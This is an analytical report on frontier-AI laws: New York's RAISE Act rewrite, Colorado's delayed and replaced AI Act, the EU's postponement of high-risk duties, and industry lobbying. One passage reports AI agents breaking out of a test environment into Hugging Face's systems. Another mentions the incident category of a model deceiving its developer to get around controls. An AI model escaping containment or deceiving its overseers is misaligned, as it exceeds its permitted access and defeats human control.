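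The most important change is who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The original bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. The attorney general could have argued in court that a company had misjudged the risk, even if it had followed its own procedures. The final law requires the company to follow the framework it wrote itself. The framework must cover ten subjects in detail, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity. But the act does not specify how much risk is too much, so a company can comply by setting a lenient threshold, describing it honestly and keeping to it.

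The original bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release. The new penalty clause provides only for fines, which come after a violation. The final law preserves remedies under other statutes, so the attorney general may still be able to get an injunction that way. The amendment also removed developers' duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the state's right to see a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's safety protocol on request.

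The bill that both houses passed contained neither an annual independent audit nor a section protecting whistleblowers, although Cooley lists both as parts of the original act that the amendment dropped. Legislators had amended the bill twice before the vote, so those provisions may come from an earlier draft. The final law goes slightly further than the passed bill on outside evaluation, because it requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to state how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model.

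The final law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. The bill would have covered the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires developers to report only three kinds of event: stolen weights or a loss of control that results in injury or death, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk.

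In July 2026, before the duties applied, AI agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Under the original wording, the developer would probably have had to report this as a failure of controls. Because nobody was hurt, the final wording would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived the developer to get out and the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

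For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to put it in the heavier tier, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. Even the original fine would have been a minor expense for the largest developers, so the loss of the injunction probably matters more.

The main gain in the final law is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has the power to write rules. The original bill named two recipients for companies' documents but gave no agency that power. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Because large developers share the office's running costs, its work depends less on each year's state budget. From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

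### Gutted, or harmonised with California?

Critics said the governor had gutted the bill. The San Francisco Public Press called the 455-line amendment "a wholesale rewrite" and argued that it made New York's law and California's almost indistinguishable in effect. The American Prospect objected that the redline replaced a safety protocol with a framework describing a developer's general approach. That criticism applies less to the final text, because the sponsors got the words "in detail" added.

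Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Cooley concluded that developers could use largely the same compliance programme in both states. The sponsors had opposed the redline but defended the result. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

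It is fair to say that the rewrite "gutted" the bill's power to stop a dangerous release. It removed the ban, the duty to prevent unreasonable risk and the injunction, and the remaining duties are mostly to disclose information and keep promises. The word is too strong for the act as a whole, because the reporting system survived and the state gained a regulator. Compared with California's law, New York's has a shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, a registration requirement and an office that can add reporting duties by rule. It is weaker on whistleblowers, whom California's law specifically protects.

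Harmonisation is a good argument for some of the changes. If two states define a frontier model differently and require differently organised safety documents, developers pay for extra paperwork that may make nobody safer. But harmonisation didn't require removing the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because a company can obey that ban and also publish everything California requires. A higher maximum fine also doesn't add to the costs of a company that complies. New York kept a stricter rule than California's on incident reports, and companies can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline.

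Hochul's complaint about specificity is a better argument against the ban. Developers had no settled test for when a frontier model's risk is unreasonable, so they might not have known that a model violated the ban until the attorney general sued. The negotiators could have defined unreasonable risk or told the new office to define it, but they deleted the ban instead.

How much the public lost from the rewrite also depends on what would have happened without it. If Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the bill, New York would have had no frontier-risk law, just as California had none after its governor's veto in 2024. She conceded more than she had presented as her best offer, which suggests that the sponsors had some bargaining power. But the talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell how much more the sponsors could have won.

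### Preparing for January 2027

The state has spent the autumn preparing to apply the law. In September, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and raised the possibility of safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). James had chosen the unit's leader and was still hiring staff.

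Neither account mentions proposed regulations or a lawsuit against the act. Unless DIGIT issues rules soon, developers will at first work mainly from the statute. Berman and Oberfield had expected challenges "early and often", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the law a possible prime target for the federal government. xAI challenged Colorado's act in court before it took effect, so a challenge in New York could come before January or soon after.

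A chapter amendment does not protect a law from being weakened again. In December 2023, Hochul agreed to sign the LLC Transparency Act, which required limited liability companies to disclose their owners, after her office negotiated the removal of a public database. The act relied on definitions in a federal law, and in March 2025 the Trump administration narrowed the federal rules to foreign companies. The legislature passed a bill to fix this, but Hochul vetoed it days before the act was due to take effect. According to New York Focus, the state law will now probably cover only foreign companies.

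Advocates told Bragg and Mellins that a partial victory also makes it hard to revive interest in whatever the governor removed, but on AI that interest has returned quickly. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, citing recent incidents. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue, and require state-licensed examiners to assess their safety practices. StateScoop reports that under the bill, DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. The bill would restore much of what the sponsors lost in 2025 and go further in several ways. If both houses pass it, the governor could again offer to sign it in return for a rewrite.

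## Postponing the start date: Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's governor signed the state's 2024 AI Act before its terms were settled, whereas New York's governor negotiated the terms of the RAISE Act before signing it. Colorado's act was not due to take effect for another 21 months, and both its opponents and its sponsors tried to rewrite it in that time. The EU allowed more than two years before its duties for high-risk AI systems would apply, then postponed them six days before the first were due to begin.

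### Why lawmakers allow so much time

Companies need time to prepare. To comply with Colorado's act, a bank or an employer would have had to find every AI tool that influenced its decisions about people, get documents from each supplier and assess each tool's impact.

A distant start date is also politically useful because it lets people approve a law before settling its details. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of SB 24-205, shows that the bill was introduced on 10 April 2024 and received its final votes on 8 May. Legislators spent four weeks on a law that regulated most of the state's large employers, and left many of the arguments for later. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May "with reservations". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024),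 he asked industry leaders and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions". The consumer group Consumer Reports wanted legislators to use the same months to strengthen the law.

Each legislative session before the start date gives both sides another chance to change the law. Suppose, for illustration, that the legislature has a 25% chance of weakening the law in each session, and that the sessions are independent. The law then has a 75% chance of surviving one session intact, about a 42% chance of surviving three (0.75³), and about a 32% chance of surviving four. Nobody has measured the true figure, and the sessions are unlikely to be independent, since opponents can learn from a failed attempt which votes they still need.

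Colorado legislators considered the act in three sessions: the regular session in early 2025, a special session that August and the regular session in early 2026. The act was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, less than three weeks into the third session. Moving the date to 30 June added only five months, but it meant the whole 2026 session would take place before the act took effect.

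### Two years of renegotiation in Colorado

In his signing letter, which The Hill quoted, Polis encouraged the sponsors to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. Less than a month later, he wrote another letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's chief sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez. They promised to address some of the complaints and were willing to delay enforcement, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. From June 2024, then, companies knew that the act's author and its enforcer both expected the text to change, so they had little reason to spend money complying with the existing version.

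Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced a revision, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, it would have removed the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The sponsors were therefore willing to give up the act's central duty a year before the legislature dropped it. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the bill would also have delayed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers, up from 50.

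The Colorado Technology Association opposed even this weaker version and asked for a later start date instead. On 5 May Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve his own bill, and it voted 5 to 2 to do so, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Later that day Polis, Weiser and four other Democratic politicians urged legislators to postpone the act until January 2027. The next night, supporters tried to add that date to SB 25-322, a bill making technical changes concerning the attorney general's office. Titone's amendment to use 14 April 2026 instead failed, Colorado Politics (2025) reported. She then kept talking until SB 25-322 ran out of time, according to Government Technology, so the February date stood.

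Polis put the act on the agenda again in August, when he called legislators back mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying beforehand, "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session." On the session's first day, a Senate committee voted 3 to 2 to reject Senator Mark Baisley's bill to repeal the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025).

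Rodriguez thought he had a deal by the evening of Sunday 24 August. It included simpler disclosures, a right for consumers to correct information about themselves, and a new division of liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them (Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*). The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, which he said disliked the liability terms (Denver7's *Colorado's special session comes to dramatic end with collapse of AI deal*). He then cut his thirteen-page rewrite down to a change of date (Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*).

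The House voted for a start date of 1 October 2026, then accepted 30 June, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). Titone took her name off the bill and urged colleagues to reject it. The bill passed 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it.

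Companies that objected to the act had turned down two compromises in four months and were in a better position than before. By holding out for a postponement, they avoided having to comply with a compromise and kept the chance of getting a law they liked better. This strategy would be risky if everyone believed the start date was fixed, because a company that refused the weaker law would soon face the stronger one. Some of that risk remained in May 2025, but much less after August.

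Rodriguez also had a deadline, because the 2026 session was his last before term limits forced him out. He was the lead Senate sponsor of the replacement, SB 26-189. The co-sponsors included Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act, and Titone, who had fought its postponement. The 2024 act had passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. Only seven members across both chambers voted against its replacement. By then, the old act's start date had lost much of its force. After xAI sued in April, Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

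### What the second law kept and dropped

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers many of the same decisions as the 2024 act, including those on jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It differs mainly in what it requires companies to do before any harm occurs. In the comparison below, a developer is a company that builds or sells an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it to make decisions.

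| Measure | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | No such duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management | Deployers run a risk programme, assess impacts and review each system yearly | None required; developers and deployers keep records for three years |
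| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice | When AI is a substantial factor in a decision, and whenever a consumer interacts with an AI system | Before AI materially influences a decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, and human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
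| Exemptions | Insurers and banks under comparable rules; businesses with fewer than 50 workers, from some duties | Most insurance and health-care decisions, and federally regulated medical devices; lenders and schools can rely largely on existing federal procedures |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to cure most violations until 2030 |

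Under the old act, a company that took the steps listed in the statute, such as carrying out impact assessments, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. This would have given companies a reason to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new act, a rejected job applicant can find out that an AI tool influenced the decision and ask for a person to review it. But the act does not require the employer to check whether the tool rejects one group more often than another, and a single applicant can't see that pattern. EPIC considers the loss of the risk programmes and impact assessments one of the most important changes.

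The health-care exemption is also broad. Hospitals and health insurers that are subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in decisions about employment or financial assistance. Out-of-state providers do not get this exemption.

The new act is stricter in some places. It has no exemption for small businesses. It also voids contract terms by which a developer or deployer shifts the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Because of this rule, Holland & Knight (2026) called for an immediate review of contracts with AI suppliers. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly lose the right to a cure period, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators each year how many cases the office has brought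 and how many cure periods it has offered.

The maximum fine is unchanged, but companies have fewer duties they can violate, so the fine is a poor measure of how much the law changed. For the budget year ending in June 2027, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

### Missing standards in the EU

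The EU delayed its high-risk duties for a more concrete reason. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust. Technical standards are supposed to turn these phrases into tests and procedures that an engineer can follow. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following that standard complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may use another method, but they must design it themselves and persuade the authorities that it is good enough.

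The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the AI standards by April 2025, but they did not. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies and the bodies that would assess products. Parliament and the Council gave these two delays as their main reasons for postponing the duties in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that made the change. If the original dates had stood, companies in some countries would have had to comply without a standard to follow or an authority ready to answer their questions.

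The argument has limits, because the AI Act already let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, and these would have given companies the same presumption of conformity. The preamble lists common specifications among the things that were late. Public bodies therefore caused most of the delay, and the people whom the high-risk rules protect lost protection as a result. However, they lost less than the length of the postponement suggests, because a duty that no authority is ready to enforce protects people only where companies choose to comply.

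The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council removed the link to readiness and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but it also gave them the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready early.

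Legislators had good reasons to drop the link between the start date and the completion of the standards. Employees of the companies that must follow the standards help to write them, so the link would have rewarded those companies for working slowly. A fixed date removes that reward, unless companies expect legislators to move the date again.

The postponement took effect only six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Legislators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament voted on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council on 29 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the regulation's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to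 27 July. Until then, the August deadline was still law. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, advised companies to keep separate plans ready for August 2026 and December 2027. Companies that prepared on time spent money that others saved by gambling on a postponement.

The new dates also increase the number of systems that may never have to comply. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The cut-off for this exemption moved with the start date. According to the preamble, one lawful sale is enough to qualify a whole type and model, and the company can then keep selling identical units without extra requirements or certification. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030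 in any case. Most software changes often, which should limit the effect, but companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid calling later updates significant.

### What else the Omnibus changed

| Rules | Original start date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
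| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New prohibitions on sexual imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

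Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls the change to the high-risk dates a "stop-the-clock mechanism" and stresses that the underlying obligations have not changed. This is largely true of AI used in decisions about people, but less so of AI in products. The Omnibus took machinery out of the act's direct high-risk regime and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

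The EU weakened at least one duty already in force, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent information site, concludes that it rolled back nothing already in force. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.

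Parliament and the Council also resisted some of the cuts the Commission wanted. Companies that decide their system falls outside the high-risk category must still register it in a public EU database. Freshfields notes that the Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, which survived in a lighter form. Without it, outsiders would have had trouble learning which companies had exempted themselves.

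The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to systems built for that purpose, and to general image generators whose users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus entered into force. The EU can evidently set a short lead time when the harm has visible victims and few legislators want to defend the product.

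The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, including cases where two companies in the same corporate group divide the work. It has the same authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to give them access to its systems, and the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a national authority asks the office to investigate a suspected violation, it has four months to say whether it will act. These changes make it harder for a large developer to benefit from a lenient or understaffed national regulator, but much of the enforcement now depends on how active one office chooses to be.

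### General-purpose models kept their dates

The EU's rules on general-purpose models are its closest equivalent to the American frontier-risk laws. Providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Omnibus did not change the articles that contain these duties, their start date of 2 August 2025, or the article that lets the Commission fine providers, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers still have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

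The Omnibus made one direct change, which concerns the codes of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and make it valid across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Providers can still rely on a code that passes the assessment, so the change makes little practical difference to them.

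Guidance for general-purpose models was also late. Their code of practice came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, but the EU kept the start date. A code takes less time to write than a full set of standards, and only a small number of companies needed it. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the duties had been in force for more than three months and the largest developers had already decided how to comply, so a postponement would have had to suspend a working system. This fits the view that laws are safer from being weakened once they apply, but it doesn't prove it, because the model rules also differed from the high-risk rules in how many companies they covered and how many industries opposed them.

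### Two other ways to give companies time

South Korea kept its start date and postponed the fines. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, came into force on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. The government announced that it would not impose fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), for at least the first year. Companies still had to start complying, and officials could see which rules caused trouble in practice. But a government can extend a grace period without a vote, so a temporary promise not to fine anyone may become permanent without much public attention.

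California postponed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, and widened the rules at the same time. The act, signed in 2024, requires providers of popular generative AI systems to mark the content their systems produce and to offer a free tool for detecting it. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A follow-up law, AB 853, delayed that by seven months to 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking duty was then also due to start. AB 853 also extended the rules to more of the route by which fake images reach the public, adding duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

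### When a delay repairs a law

Postponing a law always weakens it in one respect, but can also partly repair it if, by the new date, companies or regulators will have something they need and lacked on the old one. In the EU, they need technical standards and working national authorities. Colorado lacked a political agreement in August 2025, and the bill that moved the date did not require anyone to write rules, publish guidance or build up an office in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* describes the delay as a way to give legislators more time to consider substantive amendments, which makes it an early stage of a rewrite.

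The delay made Colorado's act easier to replace. No employer had ever had to run the required risk programme and no rejected applicant had ever used the right to appeal, so nobody lost anything they already had. There is no way to know whether this changed the result. The sponsors had offered to drop the reasonable-care duty before any postponement passed, and the legislature could have replaced the act in May 2026 even if it had been in force since February. A court might also have blocked it.

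The EU's delay looks more like a repair, because the high-risk duties for decisions about people remain in the law and have a fixed date. But nothing happens automatically if the standards are late again. Under the preamble, the Commission should have support for companies in place in good time, but there is no consequence if it doesn't. The Commission must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. If the standards are still unfinished by then, companies will be able to make the same case for postponement that succeeded in 2026. Legislators will have about as much time to act on it as they took over the Omnibus only if the Commission proposes a delay by the spring.

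## Lobbying after a law has passed

Companies that lose a legislative vote can keep trying to change the law before it starts to apply to them, and often afterwards. They may meet less opposition after the vote, because reporters and voters have turned to other issues and the remaining arguments are about details. Such lobbying could explain much of what happened in Colorado, New York and the EU, but lobbying records show who tried to influence a law and rarely whether they succeeded.

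### Why companies may do better once attention fades

Suppose a law costs each of 100 companies $1 million a year and gives each of five million residents a benefit worth $30. The benefits total $150 million and the costs $100 million, but every company has a good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any resident would give up a day's pay to defend the law. The economist Mancur Olson made the general version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). While a bill is in the news, politicians may side with the residents anyway, because they expect credit from voters. After the vote they already have that credit, and few voters will notice an amendment.

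In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on hostile takeovers. He found that managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention. The managers had well-funded lobbyists and seats on the informal working groups that drafted the rules, and politicians deferred to their expertise. These advantages counted for much less on subjects that angered voters, such as executive pay.

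*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, analysed almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the draft and the final version. Agencies shifted towards the wishes of business commenters, and shifted further when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. The study found no similar shift towards other groups. This is a correlation, and companies may have persuaded agencies by supplying facts the agencies lacked. The study also covers only rulemaking by agencies, which is one of several ways to weaken a law, and legislators rather than agencies have made most of the changes to AI laws so far.

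If Culpepper is right, industry should do best when talks are private and technical. Colorado is a rough test because many of the same groups bargained over the same act, first in public and then in private.

### Who lobbied in Colorado

More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill in the August 2025 special session, according to an Axios Denver count cited in Business Law Today. Colorado Sun reporter Taylor Dolven put the number of groups at 127 in an interview for *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Colorado has 100 legislators, and Bzdek (2025) wrote in *The big winner of the special session* that the tech industry's lobbyists outnumbered them by fifty. That overstates the industry's share, since Axios's count included lobbyists hired by health care companies.

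The total was also not unusual for Colorado. Dolven's colleague Jesse Paul told Lima-Strong that it "wasn't eye-popping", although feelings were unusually sour. In the 2026 session, more than 200 companies and organisations hired lobbyists to track a single worker-safety bill, according to Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026). Those clients had months to hire lobbyists, while the special session lasted six days. Total lobbying spending in the state reached a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, more than double the figure a decade earlier, as Bzdek notes. None of these figures shows spending on the AI act alone.

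Many industries lobbied on the act because it covered any organisation that used AI for important decisions. Google, Amazon, Verizon and PayPal had representatives at the Capitol, as did chambers of commerce and the hospitals, banks and schools that would have had to assess the tools they bought. Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025) reported that the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote to legislators asking them to stop the act from taking effect, because they feared losing employers and spending millions of dollars on implementation.

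| Group | Special session, August 2025 | Replacement bill, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Came to prefer a plain delay; objected to the liability terms | TechNet, their trade group, wanted companies to explain less to consumers |
| Start-ups and their investors | Backed a rival bill that relied on existing law, then joined the compromise | American Innovators Network wanted the cure period to continue after 2030 |
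| Chambers of commerce | Wanted more time | The state chamber supported the bill |
| Hospitals, schools, banks and small businesses | Negotiated the compromise with unions and public-interest groups | Hospitals and educators called it more workable than the 2024 act |
| Unions and civil society groups | Backed the compromise | Unions wanted to remove the cure period |

Legislators may listen more readily to local hospitals and schools than to technology companies, because every district has hospitals and schools and they serve the public. But in August 2025, these organisations were among those most willing to reach a deal. EPIC (2025), which testified for Rodriguez's bill and against the rival one, said his bill came out of negotiations between labour and public-interest groups on one side and schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses on the other.

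Small firms did not all take the same position. Colorado Politics quoted one chamber of commerce leader who argued that small businesses could not afford the coming requirements. The Colorado Independent AI Coalition claimed to represent smaller technology companies and hired one of the Capitol's most powerful lobbyists, but Paul could not establish who was behind it. He doubted that it was a front for the largest companies, because their lobbyists were fighting against it.

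The largest companies objected to joint and several liability, under which a person harmed by an AI system could recover the full amount from either its developer or the company using it. A developer could then have had to pay for a customer's misuse of its product. Paul said the companies thought Rodriguez's bill would be worse for them than the act they had spent a year attacking, and they complained that the others had made the deal without them. Rodriguez tried to withdraw the liability amendment, but it was too late to save the agreement.

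The unions and consumer groups could not save the compromise either, but they had influence with Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate's calendar. The rival bill, which would have replaced most of the act with a restatement of existing law, failed quickly despite support from investors and, reportedly, from the governor's office.

### The move to private talks

Colorado's first task force on the act debated in public and failed to agree. In 2025, Governor Jared Polis convened a second group, which met in private. He did so on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Its members included unions, consumer groups and business associations, and all of them approved a draft in March 2026, according to TSS Colorado's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets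 unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

Legislators introduced the group's draft as the replacement act with one significant change. The draft gave companies up to 90 days to fix a violation, and this provision had no end date. Rodriguez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", cut the period to 60 days and made the provision expire in 2030. The bill also left out a right for individuals to sue, which business leaders had fought. Nobody testified against the bill at its first hearing.

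This sequence fits Culpepper's account well. While reporters were present, months of pressure won the companies only a delay, and Business Law Today argued at the time that this proved the law was resilient. After the private talks, the legislature dropped the act's central duties. When the text returned to a public committee, the main change made there favoured consumers.

The private group also included labour and consumer representatives, and privacy can help both sides make concessions that they would have to denounce in public. A coalition of progressive and labour groups was "cautiously optimistic" about the result, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*. These groups had less bargaining power than in 2025. By the time the bill appeared, xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the old act in court and the attorney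 general had agreed not to enforce it, so rejecting the compromise might have left consumers with nothing. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, supported disclosure but told the committee that workers would have fewer protections without the old act's risk assessments.

Companies also had a legitimate reason to lobby late. Paul thought the industry had a fair complaint that the legislature left it out when hurrying the 2024 act through. So in some of their later lobbying, companies were making arguments they would normally have made before the vote.

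### How urgency narrows consultation in the EU

In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act's high-risk duties and its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission refused within days. In November, however, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The letter's influence on that proposal is unclear, because late technical standards also gave the Commission a reason to postpone.

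The evidence is better on how the Commission prepares such packages. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three sets of urgent proposals, on corporate sustainability rules, farming and migrant smuggling, and found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. She signed the findings in November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) describes what her staff found in the files.

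The sustainability package, known as Omnibus I, is the closest parallel because it also postponed and simplified duties that companies were about to face. The Commission skipped the usual impact assessment and public consultation. It relied partly on a two-day event with selected participants, mostly from industry, and could not explain how it had chosen them. Its own departments had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, to comment on the draft, instead of the usual period of at least ten working days. On farming, the Commission consulted the four main farming organisations and no environmental groups.

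The Commission replied that it had gathered enough evidence and that its consultation rules are not legally binding. It also argued that Omnibus I was urgent because the reporting duties would soon apply. If officials accept that reasoning, an approaching start date can help companies, because it creates a deadline for changing the law that justifies a short consultation. Short consultations favour organisations that already have staff in Brussels and a prepared list of demands.

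The inquiry did not cover the Digital Omnibus, so it can't show that the Commission prepared the AI Act's postponement in the same way. Parliament and the Council also spent seven months on that proposal, which gave other groups time to respond, and rejected some of its cuts.

### Money in New York and the campaign against Alex Bores

Fewer figures are available for lobbying on New York's RAISE Act. American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state in 2025, according to Lapowsky. The network asked for changes to Colorado's replacement act a few months later. Much larger sums than it spent in New York soon went into an election.

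Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, favours lighter AI regulation and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024. Such a group can also influence politicians it never attacks, who may avoid the subject after seeing what happened to a colleague.

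The first major target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In December 2025, more than six months before the primary, the super PAC released an advertisement attacking him over the act. Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding that same week what to do with the bill. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that the super PAC had frightened her. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations do not affect the government's decisions.

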